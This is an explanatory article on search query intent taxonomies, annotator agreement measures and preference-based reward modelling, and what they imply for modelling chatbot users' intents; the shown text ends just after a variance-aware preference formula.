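# Lessons from search engine query intent taxonomies for modeling what chatbot users want

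## What query intent is and how intent labels are used

Query intent is what a person is trying to achieve with a search engine query, as distinct from the query's subject. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of how to find documents in large collections, have sorted queries by intent since about 2000, mostly to use the labels for training and evaluating search engines. Chatbot developers now also have to work out what each user wants, though their users type longer messages and get one written reply instead of a page of links.

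Someone who searches for "San Francisco" may want a hotel room, a map or the weather forecast, and the query doesn't show which. In *A taxonomy of web search* (2002), Broder used this example to explain that the search engines then emerging would try to offer direct links for all three. Broder, who did most of this work at the search company AltaVista, also warned that inferring intent from a query is "usually a wild guess".

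### The basic terms

A *request*, or q, is whatever a person types into a search engine or chatbot. Classical information retrieval assumes that a request comes from an *information need*, a lack of information that leads someone to consult a retrieval system. The textbook page *An example information retrieval problem* describes the query as an attempt to communicate this need, and the query can fail to express it fully. For example, someone who types "pipeline leaks" would also want a document about a pipeline rupture, even if it never uses the word "leak".

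Broder argued that many people use a search engine to reach a site they already have in mind, or to buy or download something, rather than to find information. He therefore sorted queries into informational, navigational and transactional. The term *intent* covers all of these aims, and for chatbots it also includes aims such as writing stories or code. *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024) defines intents as the specific needs or goals a person has when using a service. It notes that intent changes what counts as a good reply, which should be brief and accurate for a factual question but rich and inventive for brainstorming.

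A query's intent is different from its topic, though the two are easy to confuse. Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues asked people to label their own Google queries for *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments* (2013), and one person who searched for "photosynthesis" wanted images. The topic is biology whether the person wants a diagram or an explanation.

An *intent taxonomy* is a fixed set of intent categories, with definitions, that annotators can assign to any request. Some taxonomies have several *facets*, which are independent dimensions on which annotators label the same request. Verberne and colleagues used seven, including topic, type of action, and how far a good result depends on the time or place of the search. Other taxonomies are a single flat list, and these tend to mix dimensions such as task and topic. *Intent-Aware Caching for Efficient LLM Serving* (2026)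 lists thirty categories, including both "summarization" and "health_medical_info". A request to summarise an article on diabetes fits both categories. If task and topic were separate facets, annotators could label the request on each.

An *ambiguous* request has words with more than one meaning, such as "java", while an *underspecified* request has a clear meaning but leaves out something the answer depends on. *An Intent Taxonomy for Questions Asked in Web Search* (Cambazoglu, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about how much area a 25 kg bag will cover, which no one can answer without knowing what kind of bag it is. The intent can be clear even when the words are ambiguous. In the question "what is nkg", the letters could stand for several things, but the person plainly wants a definition.

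A *multi-intent* request can have more than one aim. Cambazoglu and colleagues cite "tree top resorts gatlinburg", which could come from someone who wants to find the resort on a map, book a room, read reviews or open its website. One person may have several of those aims at once, or different people may type the same words with different aims. The words alone do not show which is the case. Someone with several aims needs a response that covers all of them, whereas someone with one aim needs only the part that addresses it.

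The usual way to describe the second case is to give each intent a probability. In *Diversifying Search Results*, Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009) write P(c|q) for the probability that a query q belongs to category c, with the probabilities for one query adding up to 1. Their example is "Flash", which could mean the Adobe software, the hero Flash Gordon or a British village, and they suppose a 0.6 probability that the query is about technology. Their categories were topics, and replacing topics with intents gives the *intent distribution*, P(i|q). For "San Francisco", it might be 0.5 for hotels, 0.3 for maps and 0.2 for weather (invented figures).

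P(i|q), the probability of intent i given query q, can mean either the share of people typing that query who have that intent, or the system's best estimate of the probability that the current user has it. The two are equal only when the system knows nothing else about the user. In a conversation, it usually knows more. For example, "give me 10 more" has no recognisable intent by itself, but its intent is obvious after a request for ten slogans. For a chatbot, q therefore has to include the earlier messages.

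### From categories to a working system

Cambazoglu and colleagues describe how intent labels are normally produced and used. Someone settles on a taxonomy and writes guidelines that explain each category with examples. Human annotators then label a sample of queries. Because a search engine receives far more queries than people could read, engineers use the labelled sample to train a classifier, a program that assigns categories to new queries. Another part of the engine then uses the classifier's output. It might reorder the results, rewrite the query, or choose which specialised collections to search, such as images or maps.

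The guidelines might require annotators to label a bare city name, such as "San Francisco", as "travel planning" unless something suggests otherwise. A classifier trained on their labels learns this pattern, and the engine moves hotels to the top of the page, so a person who wanted the weather has to scroll. The engineers may never notice, since the classifier will do well on any test that uses the same annotators' labels.

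Some of these steps can be automated. *ORCAS-I* (2022), a dataset of search queries, gets its intent labels through weak supervision, in which rough automatic rules replace most of the manual work. Language models have taken over even more of the work for chatbots. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of how people use Microsoft's workplace chatbot M365 Copilot Chat, took its candidate categories partly from product managers and partly from a language-model procedure run on a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4.1-mini then assigned the labels. It was given one randomly chosen message from each conversation, three other messages from the same conversation as context, and instructions containing the list of intents. The instructions served as the annotation guidelines, and the model was both annotator and classifier. This saves a good deal of labour, but the labels may still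 be wrong.

### Reliability, validity and kappa

Intent labels can be judged on reliability and validity. *Reliability* is how consistently different annotators give the same request the same label. *Validity* is how well an annotator's label matches what the person who wrote the request meant. Suppose someone searches for "photosynthesis" wanting pictures, and two annotators both decide that the searcher wanted text to read. Their labels are reliable on this query because they agree, but they are not valid. Reliability is much easier to measure because it requires only a second annotator. To measure validity, researchers need to ask the searcher, whom they usually cannot reach when working from old logs.

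The obvious measure of reliability is the percentage of requests on which two annotators agree, but this can be badly misleading when one category is very common. Suppose annotators A and B each label 100 requests as "informational" or "other":

| | B: informational | B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: informational | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| A: other | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 requests, which sounds respectable. But each of them chose "informational" 90 times out of 100, and two people who did that at random, without reading anything, would agree quite often too. Both would say "informational" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and "other" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes 0.82 in total. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

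kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance. As a rule of thumb, the textbook page *Assessing relevance* treats a kappa above 0.8 as good, 0.67 to 0.8 as fair, and anything lower as a dubious basis for an evaluation, though the exact cut-offs depend on what the data are for.

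A and B could have worked carefully and still got this low score. At least one of them chose "other" for 18 requests, and they agreed on only 2 of those. A classifier trained to recognise "other" would have almost nothing consistent to learn from, which the 84% agreement figure does not show. Had each annotator used the two categories equally often, the same 84% would have given a kappa of 0.68. A kappa value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how evenly the annotators used the categories, and comparisons between studies with different taxonomies need some care.

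Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators and to data with missing labels. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above, the two-annotator formula in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives about 0.12, nearly the same as kappa. Either coefficient can also measure validity if one of the two sets of labels comes from the people who wrote the requests.

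### How developers train chatbots on preferences

A search engine can use an intent label when someone types a query. A chatbot can do the same, but its developers can also use intent earlier, when they train the model.

A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned only to continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush's name, followed by executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave only the name and the dates of his two terms.

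The first step in that further training is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers collect requests together with good replies and train the model to produce replies like them. But good replies are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is often no single correct reply to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, note that people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one. The second step therefore uses *preference comparisons*, in which annotators see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. In one comparison reproduced in the survey, the question is who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a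 recent source. The annotator preferred the second reply but recorded no reason, so the choice could reflect the correct name, the caution or the fuller answer.

Developers then train a *reward model* on many thousands of such choices. It takes a request q and a reply y and returns a score, r(q, y). The standard assumption is that the probability of an annotator preferring reply y₁ to reply y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

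P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(q, y₁) − r(q, y₂)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the last step, the chatbot generates replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model is imperfect, and unchecked training would favor replies that score well because of its flaws, so a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its fine-tuned starting point. Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Lambert also stresses that preference training is now only one part of the process, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

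The score r(q, y) does not take the user's intent as an input. Suppose 100 annotators compare two replies to "San Francisco", a travel itinerary and a weather forecast. Sixty imagine someone planning a trip and choose the itinerary, while forty imagine someone packing a bag and choose the forecast. The best-fitting gap in scores is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in favour of the itinerary. This gap reduces two groups' clear and opposite judgements to one weak preference, and training on it pushes the chatbot towards the itinerary for everybody.

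*Intent-conditioned training* makes the target reply, or its score, depend on the intent as well as the request, so that r(q, y) becomes r(q, y, i). The itinerary can then score high for the trip and low for the packing. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits the judgement into choosing a context that resolves what the request left open and then deciding which reply is better in that context. The paper found that existing preference models benefited from added context but failed to take full account of it. In its experiments the context came with the request. Ordinary users seldom supply one, so *A-IPO* (Wang, Ali and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate module to infer the intent from the request and adds a bonus to the score of any reply that resembles the inferred intent. If the module infers the wrong intent, the bonus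 goes to replies that serve an aim the person did not have.

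## Choosing categories for search queries

### Broder's three classes

Many later taxonomies of web queries build on the three classes Broder proposed in 2002. Each class describes a different goal the searcher may have and calls for a different kind of result.

| Class | What the searcher wants | Examples | A good result | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigational | To reach a particular site | "compaq", "Don Knuth" | That site | Usually one right answer |
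| Informational | To read something that is probably on the web already | "cars", "normocytic anemia" | One or more pages on the subject | By relevance, as in classical information retrieval |
| Transactional | To reach a site where they can do something further | Shopping, downloading music, looking up a business | A site that lets them do it | Perhaps only as appropriate or not |

The same page can be a good result for one class of query and a poor one for another. For "haaretz", the name of an Israeli newspaper, the right result is the newspaper's own site. Broder considered a list of Israeli newspapers, one click away from that site, acceptable but less desirable. For an informational query, a list like that could be what the searcher wants, and almost 15% of the people Broder surveyed said they were looking for a collection of links. Transactional results are the hardest to judge, because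 shoppers care about factors such as price and speed of service that a general search engine usually has no data on.

Broder's survey appeared in a pop-up window on AltaVista between June and November 2001. About 10% of the people who saw it responded, giving 3,190 valid returns. Broder could identify navigational queries by asking whether people wanted a specific site they already had in mind or a good site on a topic. But he could not find a simple question that separated transactional queries from informational ones, so he asked about two common kinds of transaction, buying something online and downloading a file. These made up about 24% of queries.

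The survey also asked people to describe in their own words what they were looking for. From 200 queries with these descriptions, Broder estimated that about 36% were transactional, so the two tick-boxes had missed about a third of the transactional queries. Broder counted any query that was neither navigational nor transactional as informational, so without the descriptions the missed queries would have been counted as informational too.

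Broder used the same leftover rule on a sample from AltaVista's query log, where he couldn't ask users what they wanted. He took 1,000 random queries, removed the sexual and non-English ones, and inspected the first 400 of the rest. The warning about wild guesses comes from this log analysis, and Broder called the resulting data "very 'soft'". The survey had a different weakness because people chose whether to answer it. Under 1% of its queries were sexual, compared with about 12% in the log.

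Defining a class as whatever is left over guarantees that every query gets a label, but it also hides mistakes. An annotator who fails to notice that someone wants to buy something will label the query informational, and nothing in the data will look wrong. Even Broder's examples are hard to place. The paper lists "San Francisco" as a very broad informational query, but someone who types it may want to book a hotel, which is a transaction.

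### Adding finer categories

Rose and Levinson (2004), in *Understanding user goals in web search*, kept the navigational and informational classes but replaced the transactional one with a broader *resource* class. It covers people who want to download, obtain or interact with something on the web, or to be entertained by it. Searches for song lyrics, for example, meet Broder's definition of informational because lyrics are static text that the searcher will only read, but they fit the resource class better because the searcher usually isn't trying to learn about a subject.

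Rose and Levinson also divided informational queries into five kinds: directed, undirected, advice, locate and list. *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries* (Jansen, Booth and Spink, 2008) adopted these subcategories almost unchanged and illustrated them with queries from the search engine Dogpile. "What to serve with roast pork tenderloin" is an advice query, "things to do in hollywood ca" is a list query, and "singers in the 1980s" is undirected, meaning the person wants to know whatever there is to know about the topic. Directed queries are specific questions, which may be closed, with one unambiguous answer, or open.

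By then, Jansen and colleagues wrote, there was "a bewildering number of classifications" for similar kinds of searching. They compared earlier schemes and combined them into a three-level hierarchy, with Broder's three classes at the top, then eleven subcategories, then eight finer distinctions, such as whether a download is free or may cost money. With a hierarchy like this, researchers can compare studies at the top level even when they disagree about the details, and an annotator who can't choose a subcategory can still record the main class.

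Jansen and colleagues also complained that neither Broder nor Rose and Levinson had explained exactly how they assigned queries to classes, so they wrote rules that a program could apply. The program first looked for signs of navigational intent, such as a company name, a web suffix like ".com", or a length of only one or two words. If the query failed that test, the program looked for transactional signs, such as the words "lyrics", "download" and "buy". Informational queries had their own signs, such as question words and greater length, but the program also put every query that failed the first two tests into this class.

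They ran the program on about 1.5 million Dogpile queries from a single day in May 2005. To check it, three evaluators each labelled 400 of the queries by hand, then agreed on one label per query. The program matched 297 of these labels, or 74%. Of its 103 mistakes, 85 were transactional or navigational queries that it had labelled informational.

The 74% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that labelled every query informational would have matched about 65% of the hand labels. That is the share of queries Jansen and colleagues estimated to be informational after using the errors to correct their overall figures. On the same estimates, kappa between the program and the evaluators is roughly 0.4, and the program missed more than half of the transactional queries and more than half of the navigational ones, which are the queries an engine would most need to handle differently.

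All of this concerns the top level of the hierarchy. Jansen and colleagues left automatic classification of the lower levels for future work, so their study doesn't show that a program could tell an advice query from a list query. Fine-grained categories help describe what people do, but each additional one gives annotators another boundary to disagree about and leaves fewer examples per category for training a classifier.

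### Using several facets

A hierarchy also has to put each query in one place, even if the query has several properties that matter. In 2010, Calderón-Benavides and colleagues proposed replacing the single list with nine facets. *Collection and Analysis of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent* (Sappelli, Verberne and colleagues, 2012) describes these as including genre, topic, specificity, how far the searcher needs an authoritative source, and task. The task facet, which records only whether the query is informational, is all that remains of Broder's taxonomy. Calderón-Benavides and colleagues labelled 5,000 queries by hand on every facet, making 45,000 judgements in total.

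Facets can describe many kinds of query with few definitions. *Functional Faceted Web Query Analysis* (Nguyen and Kan, 2007) uses four facets: ambiguity, which has three possible values, and sensitivity to authority, to time and to place, each marked yes or no. An annotator has to learn nine values, which produce 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. A flat list would need a separate definition for each combination.

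In practice, fewer combinations are usable because facets are rarely independent. If a query has several unrelated meanings, an annotator can't decide whether it is sensitive to place without first choosing a meaning, so Nguyen and Kan put all such queries in one group. Their sample of 100 queries filled 13 groups, and 28 fell into a single group for specific queries that need an authoritative source but don't depend on time or place.

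Facets can also be correlated. Sappelli and colleagues had 11 academics label 605 of their own Google queries on seven facets, and found that queries sensitive to location also tended to be sensitive to time (a rank correlation of 0.42). This makes some of the annotators' work redundant, but a classifier can use the correlation. *Scalable multi-dimensional user intent identification using tree structured distributions*, by Jethava, Calderón-Benavides and colleagues, predicts several facets at once from the query's words by modelling how the facets depend on one another. *A Multi-faceted Approach to Query Intent Classification* reports that classifying correlated facets together can significantly improve the results.

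### Allowing more than one label

Most of these schemes still allow only one value per facet. Jansen and colleagues gave each query one class and acknowledged that this was a limitation. They labelled "oreo" as navigational, assuming the person wanted the biscuit's website, but thought it could also be informational, with a lower probability. They had similar doubts about "zelda sheet music" and "mothers day poem". The program made most of its mistakes on queries like these. They concluded that around a quarter of queries are vague or have several possible intents, and need probabilities instead of a single label.

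Sappelli and colleagues let people choose more than one of Broder's classes for each of their queries. Their participants chose 646 classes for 605 queries, so at most 41 queries (7%) had more than one, compared with a quarter in Jansen's study. Eleven academics aren't typical searchers, and the two studies counted different things. But a plausible explanation for the gap is that Sappelli's participants knew what they had wanted, while Jansen's evaluators had to guess. Many logged queries that seem to have several intents may therefore have had only one, which the annotator couldn't identify.

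If a form only lets annotators tick several boxes, two ticks could mean that the user wants both things or that the annotator can't tell which one the user wants. These cases call for different replies, so the form needs one way to record several aims and another to record doubt.

### Does the category change the best response?

Taxonomy designers also have to decide whether to base categories on what users are trying to do or on what the system can do for them. Nguyen and Kan began with users' aims. They wanted to refine Rose and Levinson's scheme, but had trouble finding subclasses that called for different actions by a search engine. Knowing that someone is trying to learn a concept, for instance, may not help an engine decide what to do. They therefore chose facets that each came with an action:

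- If a query is ambiguous or very general, the engine can add terms to it or ask the user to choose between meanings.
- If it needs an authoritative source, the engine can favour edited or widely linked sites.
- If it is sensitive to time or place, the engine can favour recent or local pages.

The equivalent test for a chatbot category is whether the best reply changes with the label. Some categories that Nguyen and Kan couldn't use would pass it. A search engine in 2007 could only find and rank pages that other people had written, so it gained little from distinguishing advice queries from list queries. A chatbot writes its own reply, so it could answer the roast pork question by recommending one side dish and explaining why, or by listing twenty. The subdivisions of informational intent may therefore be more useful to chatbot developers than they were to the search engineers they were designed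 for.

The test can also be quantitative. With r(q, y, i) as the score of reply y to request q when the user's intent is i, the most that a set of labels can add for one request is:

gain = Σᵢ P(i|q) · max_y r(q, y, i) − max_y Σᵢ P(i|q) · r(q, y, i)

The first term is the average score when the chatbot can identify the intent and gives the best reply for it. The second is the highest average score it can get by sending everyone the same reply. The gain is zero if one reply is best for every intent.

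Suppose that 60% of people who paste in a broken function and write "fix this" just want working code, and 40% want to understand the bug. The scores out of 10 here are invented:

| Reply | Wants working code | Wants to understand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected code only | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Explanation only | 5 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Corrected code and a short explanation | 9 | 8 | 8.6 |

If only the first two replies were possible, knowing the intent would raise the average from 7.6 to 10, a gain of 2.4. The third reply serves both groups fairly well, so it cuts the gain to 1.4, and even that gain requires perfect labels. A classifier that chose between the first two replies would have to be right about 74% of the time in each group to equal the third reply. So a category can describe a real difference between users and still not be worth predicting, either because one reply suits nearly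 everyone or because the classifier makes too many mistakes.

A category can be important but hard to recognise. Nguyen and Kan used only facets that a person could judge from the query alone, so they dropped personalisation and subjectivity. But even time sensitivity seldom shows in a query's wording. In Sappelli and colleagues' data, only 2 of the 90 queries that searchers marked as highly time-sensitive contained a word related to time. Annotators can sometimes make up for this with general knowledge, such as knowing that the answer to "us president" changes every few years.

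Tying categories too closely to what a system can already do is also risky. In 2002 Broder noted that search engines satisfied transactional queries "only indirectly". A taxonomy limited to the engines' existing abilities would probably have left out a transactional class, and its users would not have learned how many people wanted to shop or download. Developers should therefore base categories on the best reply that any system could give. If their own chatbot can't yet give that reply, they can at least measure how often people ask for it.

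In *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions*, Kilian and Elsweiler (2026) name their categories after what the answer has to do for the person's task. They interviewed eight information desk workers at Munich Airport, with more than 120 years' combined experience, and collected 720 traveller requests that the workers remembered. A question beginning "Where is" sometimes calls for a location and sometimes for directions, and the wording doesn't always show which. A question about flying with a dog goes under "required action(s)" rather than a topic such as dog travel, and the same category would fit a question about a visa application. The taxonomy has 20 main categories and 86 subcategories.

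Kilian and Elsweiler's interviews provided accounts of what travellers were trying to get done, which query logs lack. But the requests are second-hand and come from one airport. The study also left out requests for a service, such as a passenger asking a clerk to cancel a hotel reservation. Many chatbot users want the chatbot to do something for them, so developers who adopted this taxonomy would have to add categories for those requests.

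## Getting annotators to agree on intent labels

A taxonomy is of little use if two people read the same definitions and then label the same query differently. Most labelling studies give annotators written guidelines and collect their labels once. Cambazoglu and colleagues worked in nine phases and recorded what went wrong, so their study is worth following in detail. Five assessors labelled 1,000 questions that people had typed into Bing. One of the five was also the coordinator, who drafted the taxonomy and ran the study.

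| Phase | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1. Draft | The coordinator wrote guidelines, 13 intent categories and four other facets |
| 2. Trial labelling | Each assessor labelled 50 questions, which took two to four hours |
| 3. Feedback | The assessors met the coordinator and reported problems |
| 4. Revision | The coordinator changed the guidelines and facets, and ended up with 16 intents |
| 5. Labelling | Each assessor labelled the 1,000 questions alone, which took 50 to 70 hours |
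| 6. Individual feedback | The coordinator sent each assessor the questions on which the other four had all agreed on a different label, without revealing that label |
| 7. Relabelling | The assessors reconsidered between 0.7% and 8.2% of their labels |
| 8. Tie-breaking | In a three-hour meeting, the assessors discussed the questions that had no majority label |
| 9. Aggregation | The coordinator gave each question the label that at least three assessors had chosen |

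### What the trial exposed

Some questions in the trial fitted none of the 13 draft intents, so the coordinator added advice, opinion and verification. Other questions fitted several intents, and the coordinator wrote exclusion rules for these. For example, the opinion category includes "Is ronaldo or messi a better player?" but excludes questions about the person asking, so "how should I invest my salary?" goes under advice.

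The draft also had a facet for whether a question was ambiguous. The assessors noticed from "what is nkg" that this facet did not distinguish ambiguous words from unclear intents. The coordinator replaced it with a facet for intent clarity, which could be single, multiple or unclear. Assessors filled in the other facets only for questions they had marked "single". The coordinator also dropped the topic facet, because it was slow to label and many questions had no suitable topic.

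A trial of 50 questions can only reveal problems with the intents that appear in it. An intent behind 1% of questions has about a 60% chance of not appearing (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), and eight of the 16 final intents were each behind less than 1% of questions.

### Why the finer scheme scored higher

The assessors also labelled the same questions with Rose and Levinson's categories as a baseline. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha after each round and, in brackets, the share of questions on which all five assessors agreed.

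| Facet | Independent labelling | After individual feedback | After tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 16 new intents | 0.661 (49%) | 0.697 (55%) | 0.719 (56%) |
| Rose and Levinson's categories | 0.207 (31%) | 0.345 (57%) | 0.397 (59%) |
| Clarity of intent | 0.317 (87%) | 0.330 (87%) | 0.410 (88%) |

The 16 new intents did better than Rose and Levinson's 11, which is surprising because more categories normally mean more boundaries to disagree about. The new intents were easier to apply in the first round, but much of the trouble with the old categories came from one assessor, whose labels matched the others' no better than chance. After that assessor made corrections, all five assessors agreed slightly more often on the old categories than on the new ones, but alpha for the old categories was still only half that for the new ones.

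Most of the remaining gap comes from skewed labels. Of the 951 questions with a single clear intent, 86.7% fell into a single Rose and Levinson category, directed-closed, which covers specific questions with one unambiguous answer. Two people labeling at random in the final proportions would agree on about 76% of questions with the old categories and about 24% with the new ones. If the assessors agreed on 80% of questions in both cases, alpha would be roughly 0.2 for the old scheme and 0.7 for the new one. The real gap was smaller, probably because the individual labels were less skewed than the final majority labels.

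*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) shows the same effect. Two annotators each judged 120 runs by AI agents. On one yes-or-no question, they agreed 74% of the time, but kappa was only 0.31 because both mostly answered "yes".

Still, the low alpha for the old scheme means that the assessors seldom agreed on which questions belonged outside the large directed-closed category. Even perfect agreement would have been of little use to an engineer, because a classifier that labelled every question directed-closed would be right 87% of the time without helping the search engine treat any question differently. Rose and Levinson designed their categories for all web queries, including searches for a particular site or a download, so a sample made up entirely of questions was bound to fall mostly into one category.

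The new scheme spreads the questions out more, but 78% of them still fall under description, quantity or entity. Only two questions fall under opinion and one under advice. The overall alpha of 0.719 is therefore almost no evidence of whether people can recognise a request for advice, which may matter much more to a chatbot developer than unit conversions.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Several of the new intents closely follow the wording of the question. The guidelines describe reason questions as mostly "why is/do X Y" and temporal ones as typically "when is X". An assessor can label "why do knees swell up" as a reason question without considering whether the person has a swollen knee and wants to know how to treat it. Assessors agreed almost perfectly on the question word itself (alpha = 0.948). They couldn't rely on question words alone, since a quarter of the questions had none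 and many others began with "what". Still, they were often agreeing on what kind of answer the question needed, which is easier than agreeing on what the person was trying to do.

Better evidence can also help annotators agree. For *ORCAS-I*, two specialists labelled 1,000 Bing queries with five intents and reached a kappa of 0.82. They could see which page the searcher had clicked, which hinted at what the searcher wanted. The clicks may not fully explain the agreement, because Rose and Levinson had found that clicked pages made no significant difference to their labels. One of the five labels was also a catch-all for informational queries that were neither factual nor how-to questions.

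In the later phases of the Bing question study, the assessors could also influence one another's labels. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, require annotators to work independently, because measuring reliability is meant to show whether other people could reproduce the labels from the same instructions. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that letting annotators settle doubts by consensus produces "deceptively higher" agreement. In the tie-breaking meeting, the assessors could see one another's labels. In the relabelling phase, they could guess that a question had come back because their colleagues disagreed with them. The coordinator had also announced a prize for the two assessors with the highest agreement, which gave everyone a reason to guess what the others would choose.

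The best estimate of the 16 intents' reliability is therefore 0.661, from the independent round. The difference between the two scores is small, but only the higher one passes 0.67, the minimum for fair agreement by the usual rule of thumb. The later phases improved the data by correcting misreadings and giving more questions a majority label, but they can't show how well the guidelines work for someone who wasn't at the meeting.

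Annotators may learn things from practice and discussion that never reach the guidelines. In *Identifying Re-finding Difficulty from User Query Logs*, Sadeghi, Blanco and colleagues asked assessors to judge from Yahoo logs whether someone was struggling to find a page they had visited before. Newcomers with basic guidelines agreed 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Detailed guidelines raised agreement to 59%, and assessors who also had earlier practice on other examples reached 79%. Sadeghi and colleagues contrast this with relevance judging for legal searches, where detailed guidelines had made no significant difference.

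Giving annotators new examples can test whether a discussion has taught them a usable rule. In *FactPICO* (2024), evaluators checking plain-language summaries of medical research discussed their disagreements, then independently labelled 15 documents they had not discussed. They agreed more on these than on the full set of 75, so the discussion had carried over to new material.

Bringing in a new annotator is a harder test of agreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators all agreed on 62% of items. When a newcomer replaced one of them, agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer marked 67% of items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30% and 25%. The experienced annotators seem to have shared a threshold that they had never managed to write down, though this one newcomer may have been unusual.

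Groups of annotators can differ in the same way. *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) compared relevance labels for health searches. Paid medical students considered whether a page would help with the patient's actual condition, whereas unpaid students tended to consider only whether it matched the query. Replacing the paid students' labels with those of unpaid students or laypeople noticeably changed which search systems scored best. Swapping labels between paid students made hardly any difference, though that swap affected only 13 of the 66 queries. Five assessors from one institution may likewise agree with one another and still differ from another team.

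### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreements come from mistakes. Two of the five assessors of the Bing questions had misunderstood how to label the entities mentioned in a question, and their agreement with the others on that facet was close to zero until they checked their work. Clearer instructions can fix problems like this, but they can't supply information missing from the request or make people want the same thing.

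Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked at why annotators disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better. They used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with several annotators per comparison, and found that preferences diverged on 39% and 24% of pairs respectively. They then sorted examples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each:

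| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

The remaining causes mostly concerned refusals and safety. These percentages are rough because three of the researchers checked their categories on only 50 examples from each dataset and reached a kappa of just under 0.6.

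Only the underspecified requests are explicitly about intent. In one, a person told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited, and each suits a different reading of the request. But some disagreements about length may also be about intent. When someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, a 53-word reply suits a person who wants a quick answer, and a 356-word reply suits one who wants help thinking it through. Most of the requests came from real users, so the annotators had to imagine what those users wanted and could easily have imagined different things.

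*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that ratings of a reply often form separate clusters or split towards opposite ends of the scale. This fits better with people judging replies by different standards than with disagreement being mostly carelessness, which would usually scatter ratings around one value.

### Keeping individual votes

A majority label hides these disagreements. In the Bing study, the five assessors disagreed about the clarity of 122 questions, but only 49 questions were finally labelled multiple or unclear, or left unlabelled. So at least 73 questions were recorded as having a single clear intent even though one or two assessors had chosen something else. Those questions would be a good place to start looking for ones that a system should clarify. HelpSteer2 originally left out its most disputed comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues could study them only because its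 creators supplied the individual annotations.

A developer who has kept the individual votes can train a classifier on the vote shares. If three of five annotators choose "advice" and two choose "process", the targets are 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes a simpler alternative that draws one label at random from the vote shares for each pass through the data. Both methods optimise the same objective on average, but random draws make training noisier on disputed examples.

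The benefits of using vote shares vary. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) is about finding arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Training on vote shares raised the proportion of these implicit cases that the model found from 61% to 71%, and these were the cases annotators disagreed about most. The two models also had different training objectives, so the vote shares may not explain the whole improvement. For image labels, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that the main gain was in calibration, meaning that the model's confidence better matched how divided people were, which accuracy scores can miss entirely. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying labels, models that were equally accurate against the majority label differed greatly in how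 well they matched the spread of votes. It also found that an existing model could produce such a spread without retraining, so votes can be useful even after a developer has trained a classifier.

Reward models need outputs that can represent disagreement, as well as data about it. Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on majority labels and on all the individual votes, then tested whether a small gap between two replies' scores indicated that annotators had disagreed. The models trained on MultiPref data scored 0.46 and 0.44, where guessing would score 0.5. A model that predicted both an average score and a variance for each reply reached 0.62, and was just as good as the standard models at predicting which reply people preferred.

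Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain why the standard model struggles. It can represent a split vote only by moving the two scores closer together, so two equally dull replies look the same as two replies that each delight half the annotators. A model with variances can tell these apart, using

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

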